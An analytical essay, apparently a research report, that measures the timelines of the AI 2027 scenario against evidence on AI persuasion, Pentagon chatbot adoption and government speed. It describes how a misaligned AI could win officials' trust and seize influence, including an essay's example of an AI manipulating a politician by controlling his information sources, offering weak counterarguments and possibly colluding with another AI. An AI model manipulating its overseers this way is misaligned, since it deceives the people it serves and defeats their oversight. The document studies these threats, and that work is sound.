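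Harms's version of *AI 2027*, in which opponents of AI become a silenced minority, requires a far larger shift in opinion than any experiment has found. The effect also fades within months, which counts against this scenario. Both problems apply to the landslides in the coup report too. The AI Futures Project's own story is mostly unaffected, because its Agent-5 influences officials rather than voters.

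This evidence covers AI models released up to early 2026. *Levers* estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive, and that a hundred times as much would add 3.2 points. On that trend, even an enormous model would be only somewhat more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size and released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. Since a change in training method can matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, the trend is a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

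Reading speed may also limit AI persuasion. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more claims per minute, it must eventually supply more than people can read. A superintelligence could use other methods. It could spend a year becoming someone's trusted companion, influence them through their friends, or arrange events that support its argument. The experiments tested text conversations of about ten minutes with an unfamiliar AI, so they can give a rough minimum for what AI persuasion can achieve but very little evidence of how much more is possible.

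Limits outside the AI are a better guide to how fast it could sway voters. Even if a superintelligence were persuading them, voters would have only a few spare hours a week, many would always support the same party, and the election would be on a fixed date. The AI might well conclude that persuading the public is a slow way to gain power and concentrate on officials instead.

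## How quickly officials come to rely on AI advice

In AI 2027, senior American officials get direct access to Agent-5 in December 2027, and by mid-2028 they almost always accept its recommendations. No government has an adviser like Agent-5, but many officials used weaker AI in 2025 and 2026, which partly tests that timetable. They adopted it about as fast as officials do in the scenario, and some military offices soon found it hard to give up. There is far less evidence that senior officials let AI decide anything important.

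User counts can blur the differences between having access to an AI, using it regularly and deferring to it. A clerk with a login has access. If he drafts letters with the AI most mornings, he uses it regularly. He defers to it only if he sends the letters without checking them.

### A million users in two months

On 9 December 2025 the US Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, which gave soldiers and civilian staff a version of Google's Gemini chatbot for unclassified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce of about three million to log in and use AI every day. The invitation appeared on screens so suddenly that one army office wondered whether hackers had sent it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*. By the end of August 2026, when the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, it counted 1.7 million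 users.

Three million people are allowed to use GenAI.mil, although OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million" personnel. At about the same time, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to* reported a little over a million unique users. That count would normally include anyone who tried the platform for one afternoon and never went back.

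According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the much stronger claim in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December. His own office's figures make that hard to believe. In May it reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since GenAI.mil launched, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in over five months, or roughly two a week. It is also about half a million prompts per working day, so even if each user sent only one prompt a day, only about half a million people could have used the platform on an average working day. Daily use would have had to triple by June for Michael's claim to be true.

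Even so, a million people tried the platform within two months. Access can spread through a huge bureaucracy at the speed AI 2027 requires, at least when the person in charge orders it and the staff already know similar tools from home.

### Drafts, briefs and second opinions

Much of the work Michael described was drafting. Staff write job descriptions with AI, and he said AI could cut the work on an annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said staff aren't allowed to bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another official, who was less impressed, pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil can't access the official's inbox or run the agents the official would like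 to build. An AI with so little access to an official's work can't become as useful as Agent-5, even if the underlying model is excellent.

On classified networks, the military uses AI for more sensitive work. Michael said in June that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI then helps choose when to strike. But people familiar with the systems told the BBC that analysts fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models to identify potential targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Perhaps the models suggest targets and a human team compiles the final list, but then the list isn't really independent of AI.

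A BBC source who had seen a demonstration of Maven, the Pentagon's intelligence platform, said officials frequently used the AI to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A general who has never used a chatbot may therefore already be reading facts chosen by an AI. In some ways this is a quicker route to influence than the one in AI 2027, because the general doesn't have to trust the AI as long as he keeps trusting his staff. It is also a weaker route, since the staff can rewrite the brief and the AI doesn't receive the general's questions.

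Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and a critic objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. A senior US Army general said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately", according to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on how AI could win officials' trust. These remarks show that both men have access to chatbots and perhaps use them regularly. But people who ask for a second opinion have usually already formed their own, and neither man said that he followed a chatbot's advice against his own judgement.

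### The football match that never happened

In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England recommended keeping fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv out of a match at Aston Villa. The force's written advice to the local safety advisory group, which assesses risks at public events, mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error came from a Google search and that the force hadn't used AI. In January 2026 he apologised and admitted that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot (Al-Monitor, 2026), and he retired the same month.

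Inspectors found eight inaccuracies in the advice, only one of which was the match the chatbot invented, so officials' trust in the chatbot doesn't seem to fully explain the case. The Chief Inspector of Constabulary concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The force had talked to Dutch police about violence around a match in Amsterdam, but the Home Secretary told Parliament that it hadn't talked to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 14th January 2026*, 2026).

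There is little sign that the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Officers accepted its false claim because it supported a case they were already making. An AI with its own aims could exploit the same habit of accepting convenient claims, as Agent-5 does, but only where officials already favor what it wants.

The police watchdog is still investigating. One allegation, according to IOPC (2026), is that a staff member found false information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. If Guildford's apology is accurate, the head of a large police force didn't know that his own advice contained something a chatbot had made up, so a survey of leaders who consult AI would have missed him. The mistake was easy to expose because anyone can look up past football results.

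### Experiments on following a machine's advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested whether people trust algorithms too much, in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with information that cast doubt on it. Those who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert.

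In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, regardless of who gave it. This resembles what happened in the West Midlands. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern, and the researchers suggested that a recent scandal had made them more careful. Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. If the researchers are right, one public failure can make a whole civil service warier, which would make it harder for an AI to gain the trust it needs within six months.

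Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If officials are similar, they would be most gullible in the first months after a rollout. That fits AI 2027 well, and may describe the Pentagon now, where 50,000 people had signed up for AI training by June, compared with 1.5 million users.

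However, the AI in these experiments gave a score or a label for a single decision. It couldn't answer objections or build up a track record over several months, and the participants weren't ministers. The experiments are decent evidence about careless habits, but they can't show how far an official would trust an adviser that had given good advice many times.

### Good reasons to believe a bad adviser

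*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* imagines AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. It argues that a salesman is the wrong model for how such AIs would persuade people. An official would trust such an AI because trusting it had worked before, and her staff and colleagues would trust it for the same reason. As in AI 2027, officials who held back from relying on AI would lose out to rivals who didn't.

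In the essay's main example, the AI wants to turn a politician against an adviser he has worked with for years, so it tells him that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes a critical report, and constituents send angry emails. Each of these seemingly independent sources depends on the AI in some way. When he asks the AI for the case against its claim, it gives him the worst arguments available. The essay suggests that an AI would only need to get people to do things that are "slightly crazy", not that it could convince them of obvious nonsense.

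Control of information is the most convincing part of this argument. The police could have caught the invented match with a quick search, but the politician can't check the claim if everything he reads has passed through the same system. This requires the AI to be in use all around him already, which the GenAI.mil figures suggest could happen within a year. A second AI from another company might expose the lie. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work reliably, because the two AIs might collude, the second might lack access to the evidence, or the politician might not know which to believe. All of these could happen, but he would at least learn that there was something to check.

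The argument that a record of success builds trust is weaker when applied to speed. In the essay, the politician learns to listen after he dismisses the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and his state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Legislators would first have to vote on the bill, and then something would have to break. An official might get a few lessons like this in a year, but Agent-5 has about six months. The essay gives no estimate of how long trust would take to build. Its author has also run tabletop exercises based on AI 2027, so the essay isn't independent support for the scenario's dates.

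### Politicians already overrule experts

Politicians have long had advisers who know far more than they do. Technical advisers often exaggerate the importance of their own field, and some have political biases. Democracies have survived these advisers despite their real influence. An AI adviser might fit into the same role.

British government scientists recommended a short lockdown in September 2020, when Covid cases were rising. Ministers refused, partly because they feared the economic damage, but after six weeks of worsening figures they ordered a four-week lockdown in England from early November. The scientists knew more about epidemics than anyone in the Cabinet, but ministers also had to listen to the Treasury and their own members of Parliament. A more intelligent adviser would have met the same resistance, since much of the argument was about which harms to accept.

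A government scientist is an imperfect comparison for an AI adviser. The scientist advises on one subject and doesn't write the minister's other briefs, answer her letters or advise her opponents. Human advisers also leave the minister to judge mostly for herself whether to believe them. An AI that served as her expert adviser and private secretary, and also summarised the news for her, would have much more control over what she considered.

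The comparison also assumes that the minister can follow the argument, with help from experts who disagree. If AI progress became so fast that she couldn't understand her options even with that help, and doing nothing also looked disastrous, she might defer to the AI because she had no better way to decide. Its persuasive skill would then hardly matter. This could happen quickly, and when it happened would depend mainly on how fast events outpaced officials' ability to understand them. The record from 2025 and 2026 doesn't test this, because officials who use today's chatbots for drafts and briefs can still understand what they are deciding.

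### Seven months to remove Claude

If officials depend on an AI, losing it should disrupt their work. In AI 2027, nobody tries to take Agent-5 away, but in 2026 the Pentagon moved to stop using Claude. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes.

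Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that an official admitted in February that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. That was seven months after the contract and perhaps two years after the government first used Anthropic's models. So reliance, at least among the staff, took between seven months and two years to develop, with AI much weaker than Agent-5.

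On 27 February, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. The war with Iran began a day later, and the military was using Claude in the fighting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

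Many users resented the order. Some tasks that Claude had done, such as searching large datasets, went back to people using Excel, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). Some staff deliberately delayed the change, and the head of IT at one federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement. One contractor complained that military users had only just become comfortable with AI. But an official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

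Officials and suppliers gave very different ideas of how long the change would take.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump | Six months to phase it out | WBHM |
| 17 March | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief | Over a month before the transition could start | Bloomberg Government |
| 19 March | Joe Saunders, head of a contractor | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement for an existing system | Air Force Times |
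| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% complete, the rest by the end of the month | Vincent |
| 5 October | The Pentagon | Use has ceased | MyJoyOnline |

It took just over seven months, if the Pentagon's statement is right, but accounts of the timing differ. Michael said in September that Maven had switched to other models months earlier, while several of the BBC's sources said that Claude was part of Maven and that the department was still using Claude a week before the announcement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when a television interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out "sort of war activities" and supply-chain work, but not other uses.

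Losing Claude was expensive and annoying, but it didn't disable the Pentagon, even during a war. Michael claimed that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he had a strong incentive to say so. The department gave up only one supplier and could buy similar models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The episode is much weaker evidence about whether it could manage without AI altogether. In the race ending of AI 2027, officials have no comparable replacement for Agent-5.

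There are hints that the best model may be harder to give up when it has a large lead and nothing else can do the same job. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff went on using Anthropic's powerful Mythos models throughout the dispute. In October, 17 former national security officials who wanted a court to reconsider the ban pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

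The ban also came from people at the top, while most of the known burden fell on analysts and programmers below them. Hegseth could order others to give up a tool without changing how he made his own decisions. In AI 2027, the officials who could ban Agent-5 would lose their own best adviser if they did. They would also have less reason to ban it, because OpenBrain doesn't refuse the military anything comparable to what Anthropic refused.

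## How long governments take over the steps that scenarios compress

The Pentagon took just over seven months to drop one AI supplier, after the President had given it six months. In AI 2027, governments do much harder things in less time. They merge an industry in a month, open zones free of ordinary regulation in three months, and agree on an arms treaty with their main rival within weeks of a summit.

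Most of these steps have a real precedent. The fastest precedent for a step shows roughly how quickly a frightened government can act, and an ordinary one shows how long the step usually takes. A scenario that is faster than any precedent isn't necessarily wrong, since no past government had a superintelligent adviser, but it should explain how the government moves so quickly.

### An order to General Motors

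In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to move most of five companies' computing power to OpenBrain. For comparison, early in the Covid pandemic, on 27 March 2020, President Trump told his health secretary to use the Act on General Motors. By 8 April the health department had announced a $489.4 million contract with the company for 30,000 ventilators, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020).

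Twelve days is very quick for a contract worth half a billion dollars, but GM had been working voluntarily with a ventilator maker, Ventec, since 20 March, according to Gardner Web's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. GM had also indicated that it would mass-produce ventilators with or without an order (Michigan Public, 2020). The contract gave the government priority over GM's other customers, which is much easier than making a company act against its will.

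Delivery took longer. GM had until 1 June to supply the first 6,132 ventilators and until the end of August for the rest, well after the projected peak of the pandemic. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, agencies placed or funded 43 contracts and agreements of this kind, worth about $3.9 billion. Nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators they ordered with priority had arrived by September.

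The order in AI 2027 is far larger, moving about 30% of the world's AI computing power, which would be worth around $300 billion on the scenario's figures for 2026. Its legal basis is also uncertain. GAO's *Defense Production Act* explains that agencies can make companies put certain orders first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. To make one company sell its computers to another, a President would probably have to rely on the power to allocate "facilities", and a judge might not agree that this power covers such a sale.

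Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that resistance from the companies would make this "a huge political and legal nightmare". They assume that nobody sues and that the companies accept token payments. Courts can be slow, but a company that did sue might win quickly, because a judge can block an order long before the case is over. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did so after eight.

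The Defense Production Act also has to be in force. In April 2025 Senator Tim Scott introduced a bill to postpone its expiry by one year, but the bill did not get past committee, according to congress.wiki's *Extend certain authorities under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025). Most of the Act's powers lapsed in October. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse. Congress revived the Act in November until 30 January 2026, and in December extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

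The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes another bill, which would extend the Defense Production Act by five years. Congress must pass this bill or a similar one for the President to have this power in November 2027. It probably will, since it has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but an earlier lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, through the Gulf War.

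### Clearances and software approval

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's contract gives its staff two months to get security clearances, which is one of the scenario's more realistic deadlines. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days for 90% of new clearances, and in 2010 the Pentagon averaged 49 days. But by 2025, a top-secret clearance took about eight months.

A President can skip most of the wait for a security clearance. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump granted immediate interim top-secret clearances, valid for up to six months, to White House staff on a list drawn up by his counsel. A President could do the same for AI researchers, but they would start before their background checks were finished, and OpenBrain has at least one spy on its staff. The slowdown ending depends on fast clearances more than the race ending does, because hundreds of alignment researchers join OpenBrain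 in about a month at the end of 2027. Many of the people best qualified for that work are foreign citizens, who normally can't hold an American clearance.

Agent-5 goes from internal use at OpenBrain to classified work for the Cabinet in about a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the purchase uses an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids most procurement rules, and carries the Pentagon's highest priority rating. That would shorten the purchase, but somebody would still have to test the software and approve it for secret networks.

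Google won a Pentagon AI contract in July 2025, and its chatbot reached GenAI.mil five months later, for unclassified work only. ChatGPT arrived there about six months after OpenAI announced that it would. One contractor estimated that replacing Claude in an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. So a month for Agent-5 is believable only if the Pentagon treats it as an update to a product it has already approved. That is possible, but it would mean accepting the most capable AI ever built on the basis of its predecessor's approval.

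### A permit in eleven days

In the slowdown ending, special economic zones are announced in February 2028 and running by May. China took longer to set up its first zones. Its leaders approved the idea in July 1979, and the legislature passed the regulations for the zones in Guangdong in August 1980.

American zones would be subject to environmental review. Full environmental impact statements took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, and in 2023 Congress set a two-year limit. In May 2025, however, the Interior Department used new emergency procedures to approve a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review, and the company broke ground in November.

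Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* seeks this kind of speed for AI. It proposes "Special Compute Zones" on federal land, where data centres and their power plants would be excluded from detailed environmental review. The plan would replace an order that President Biden signed in January 2025, which also offered federal land for AI data centres. Although the government was trying to move quickly, it aimed to have those data centres operating by the end of 2027, nearly three years after the order.

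OpenBrain has an advantage over all of these projects because it mostly buys existing car factories. For comparison, GM closed its Detroit-Hamtramck plant in early 2020 to convert it to electric vehicles and started making them there about 21 months later. That same spring, it converted a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, to make ventilators, with thousands due about ten weeks after it began working with Ventec.

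So three months is possible for a factory that makes a small device someone else has already designed. The robots are new, and there are many more of them: GM's contract averaged about 6,000 ventilators a month, whereas AI Futures Project depicts the zones as on course to make a million robots a month by mid-2028. Perfect instructions from an AI would save a lot of wasted effort on the factory floor, but they wouldn't make a supplier's furnace heat up faster.

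### Congress in a hurry

The zones would probably also need a law, which Congress could pass quickly. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CARES Act, which spent about $2 trillion on Covid relief, became law on 27 March 2020, eight days after its introduction in the Senate.

The CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, is a better guide to how fast governments ordinarily act. It had support from both parties, largely because of China. Its sponsors introduced the first version in June 2020, and the funding became law 26 months later, in August 2022. The first large factory grant wasn't final until November 2024. Covid payments, by contrast, began reaching bank accounts about two weeks after the law authorising them passed, because the tax authorities already had the details they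 needed.

Congress may reject emergency legislation even in a crisis. In September 2008, with banks failing, the House of Representatives voted down the government's $700 billion rescue plan. Share prices fell sharply that afternoon, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Emergency laws are also easier to vote for when they are temporary, as many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers were, but temporary laws would be poorly suited to factories that an AI intends to keep.

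### Treaties in weeks

In the slowdown ending, the treaty comes about a month after the June 2028 summit, and replacing the chips takes several more months. By October, the new chips are already a significant minority of the total.

The quickest nuclear arms treaty was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text ten days later. The Senate approved it in September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened. But the three countries had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and they succeeded in 1963 partly because they left out underground tests, for which they couldn't agree on inspections.

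Treaties with serious inspections have taken longer. Talks on the INF Treaty, which banned medium-range land-based missiles, opened in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, and the United States and the Soviet Union didn't sign the treaty until December 1987. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, took 21 months from the first round of talks in May 2009 to its entry into force in February 2011. Both presidents wanted it, and their negotiators could work from an earlier treaty.

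Carrying out a treaty is slow as well. The INF Treaty gave both sides three years to destroy their missiles, and New START gave them seven to meet its limits. The fastest comparable case is probably the removal of Syria's chemical weapons. In September 2013, with Syria under threat of American air strikes, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan after three days of talks. Inspectors arrived 17 days later, and the last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. Although Syria was a small state under great pressure, it turned out to have kept some of its programme.

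The slowdown ending uses special hardware instead of switching the chips off, which would be easier to verify. Both sides would have to help design the hardware and watch each other install it. An advanced chip normally spends about three months in the factory, so even with a finished design, "several months" leaves little time for delays.

A President could avoid the Senate by acting without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The US completed its withdrawal by July 1992. These exchanged pledges are the best precedent for a deal within weeks, but neither side could inspect the other, and relations were already very good.

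China and the US have never signed a nuclear arms control treaty with each other. In November 2023 their presidents agreed to hold talks on AI. A year later they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a single point that didn't require either side to give anything up.

### Taking humans out of weapons decisions

In the race ending, American commanders overcome their discomfort and take humans "out of the loop" during 2028. The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review most new ones, though the deputy defence secretary can waive all but the legal part of that review when there is an urgent military need. Some defences against incoming missiles already fire automatically, with a person watching.

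A change of policy could take a day, but deploying equipment takes longer. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds. Nuclear weapons have more protection, because Congress declared in 2024 that AI should not weaken human control over the President's decision to use them.

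| Step | Time in AI 2027 | Fastest real case | Typical case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | A month | 12 days, GM, 2020 | About a year for a contested merger review | Plausible if the companies cooperate |
| Clearances for a company's staff | Two months | One day by presidential order, 2025 | About eight months | Plausible |
| Pentagon approval of a new AI | A month, for secret work | Five months, for unclassified work | 12 to 18 months | Too fast, unless it counts as an update |
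| Law creating the zones | Not mentioned | Eight days, CARES Act | 26 months, CHIPS Act | Possible in a crisis |
| Zones in operation | Three months | 11-day review, then about ten weeks to convert a factory | Two years of review, then 21 months | Plausible for a few factories, too fast at the stated scale |
| US–China arms treaty | About a month | 87 days, test ban, after five years of talks | 21 months, New START | Too fast |
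| Carrying out the treaty | Several months | Nine months, Syria | Three to seven years | Too fast for all chips, plausible for the most important |
| Humans out of weapons decisions | Under a year | One signature for the policy | About two years for the equipment | Plausible on paper, too fast in the field |

### What a crisis speeds up

Presidential orders under existing law are usually the fastest of these steps, but they may take much longer to carry out than to sign. In January 2009 President Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay to close within a year. Congress blocked the money for moving prisoners to the United States, and the prison is still open. The orders to GM and the Pentagon worked because the people who received them could carry them out and had little reason to refuse.

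A legislature can almost match this speed when its members are scared. The CARES Act passed about 100 times faster than the CHIPS Act. The Utah mine got a shorter type of review, which was about 150 times faster than the old average for a full impact statement. GM's emergency conversion was only about nine times faster than its ordinary one. The test ban moved seven times faster than New START, or less than twice as fast if one starts counting at the end of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, which had frightened both governments.

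These are single cases that differ in many ways, so the exact ratios mean little. The gap between them is still large, and the obvious reason is that a government that waives its own paperwork must still wait for machines to be delivered and for other governments to consent.

Crises can also slow governments down. The US and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, another nuclear treaty, in June 1979 after nearly seven years of talks. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and it never came to a vote. In AI 2027, the treaty comes during an arms race, while the Chinese are considering war. That might push both sides towards a deal, as the missile crisis eventually did, or make each side's politicians unwilling to be seen signing one.

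### The slowdown ending at real speed

In the slowdown ending, nine months pass between the order of November 2027 and the first chip replacements in August 2028. The table adds up the real times for the same steps, as if each began only after the previous one ended. The factory row counts from 20 March 2020, when GM and Ventec began working together, to the first large delivery date. The typical review is two years, the current legal limit.

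| Step | Fastest real time | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power moves to OpenBrain | 12 days | 12 months |
| New researchers get clearances | 1 day | 8 months |
| Congress passes a law for the zones | 8 days | 26 months |
| Environmental review | 11 days | 24 months |
| Factories convert | 73 days | 21 months |
| Treaty talks, signature and entry into force | 87 days | 21 months |
| Inspectors start work | 17 days | 2 months |
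| Total | 209 days | 114 months |

The whole chain takes just under seven months at record speed, which is less than the scenario allows. At ordinary speed it takes nine and a half years, and the first inspectors would start work in 2037.

Many of the steps can overlap. Researchers can get their clearances while lawyers arrange the transfer of computers, and diplomats don't need to wait for factories. But the law, the review and the conversion have to happen one after another, and inspections have to follow the treaty. If all the steps that can overlap start in November 2027, the whole process would take about three and a half months at the fastest times, with the treaty finishing last. At the typical times it would take about six years, with the treaty in force in August 2029, inspectors at work that October, and the zones finishing last, in late 2033.

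The steps in the story can't overlap quite that much. China wants a deal partly because the November order gives OpenBrain so much computing power, and the President tries racing before he tries negotiating seriously. The AI that brokers the treaty doesn't arrive until April.

So the slowdown ending is possible on institutional grounds, but it requires nearly every step to go about as well as it ever has. If each of the seven steps had an independent 70% chance of matching its record, all seven would do so about 8% of the time. The true figure should be higher because one crisis would speed up several steps together, but a crisis helps the treaty less reliably than it helps the other steps.

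The 87 days for the treaty also understate how long it took, because they leave out the years of talks that came before. Counting from the end of the missile crisis raises the fast total from seven months to about 15, even if every other step happens at record speed. Harms wrote in his commentary for MIRI that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Getting a verified treaty with China in the same summer would nearly take a miracle, though no single step on the American side would.

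### Which delays an AI adviser could remove

Faster drafting would save little time on emergency bills. Congressional staff wrote the CARES Act, which runs to more than 300 pages, in days, so an AI that wrote it in a minute would have saved at most a week. AI could save more time on ordinary business. Much of the time in a clearance or an environmental review goes on collecting records, checking them and writing them up, often after a long wait in a queue. An AI that did this work well might cut eight months to a few weeks. It might also shorten software testing, where a contractor's 12 to 18 months surely include a lot of form-filling.

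New START needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and getting them took more than eight months after the presidents signed the treaty. Several Republicans first wanted promises of more money for nuclear weapons laboratories. With an AI, the White House could have learned on the first day which promises would win which senators, and that might have saved some months. But senators often hold out because delay gets them better terms, and they would have had AI advisers too.

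Negotiators' skill may not be the main obstacle in arms talks either. In July 1982, less than a year into the INF talks, the American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it. They signed a treaty more than five years later, after the Soviet Union had a new leader. Two superintelligences could presumably have found a compromise in seconds, as they do in AI 2027, but the same two governments would still have had to approve it.

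The AI Futures Project would reply that both governments trust their AIs by then. If they do, bargaining could take weeks instead of years, because negotiators spend most of those years working out what the other side will really accept and whether it will cheat.

Senate hearings, weapons tests and background checks take time partly so that people can find mistakes. An honest AI could make them faster and better. But officials remove the check if they let an AI speed up the review of itself or of a plan it wrote. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Chinese government tests DeepCent-2 and wrongly concludes that it is aligned. A slower test by people who didn't rely on DeepCent-2 would have been worth the delay.

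The most useful thing an AI could do is prepare early. Most of the fast cases had a head start. The PATRIOT Act reused powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years, GM had a partner with a working ventilator, and the test ban followed five years of argument. Human or AI advisers could draft a law or treaty long before a crisis makes it possible to pass. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) takes roughly this view of an agreement with China, and rejects the common objection that the US could never tell whether China was complying. If the paper is right, the years of preparatory talks could already be largely over when a President decides to act. The President would still need China's leader to make the same decision, and would probably need the votes of 67 senators.

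## What politics did in 2025 and 2026, set against the scenarios

An emergency law or a treaty needs politicians who think AI is worth acting on and voters who will reward them for it. In the race ending of AI 2027, mass opposition forms in October 2027, about two months before Agent-5 reaches the Cabinet, and it comes too late to change the outcome. The politics of 2025 and 2026 partly test that timing, because AI alarmed many people well before anyone had built anything like Agent-5.

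### Three political predictions

AI 2027 contains little politics before 2027, but it makes three predictions specific enough to check. In mid-2026, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research, and a collective led by DeepCent gets almost half the country's AI computing power. In late 2026, the Pentagon "quietly but significantly" expands its contracts with OpenBrain, although bureaucracy slows integration. Around the same time, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

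| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts grow, but integration is slow | Large contracts from July 2025, then over a million users of chatbots by early 2026 | Right direction, but too late and too quiet |
| China centralises AI research | Rival Chinese companies went on releasing their own models | Apparently wrong so far |
| 10,000 people protest in Washington | Opposition also spread through elections and local votes | Right about the mood, too modest about its reach |

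The prediction about the Pentagon in AI 2027 was the most accurate. The department signed contracts with several leading AI companies more than a year earlier than in the scenario. The scenario also had the department start quietly, whereas Hegseth publicly ordered three million people to use a chatbot. AI 2027 was right that new systems for classified work would take a long time to approve.

AI 2027's prediction that China would gather its best researchers and secrets into one guarded project looks wrong. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others still compete, and they publish many models that anyone can download, which a government running such a project would have little reason to allow. Beijing could still be privately steering chips towards a favourite company. But the mistake may not matter much for American politics. In AI 2027, centralisation keeps China close enough to frighten Washington,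 and the real Chinese companies have done the same while competing with each other.

The size of a march is a poor measure of opposition to AI. Ten thousand people are about one American in 34,000, and far more people than that have acted against AI in other ways, whether or not ten thousand march in Washington before the year ends. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

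### Why the 65% grade doesn't apply to politics

The AI Futures Project team has graded only its predictions for 2025, none of which were political. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify, and they thought most of their other predictions were on schedule.

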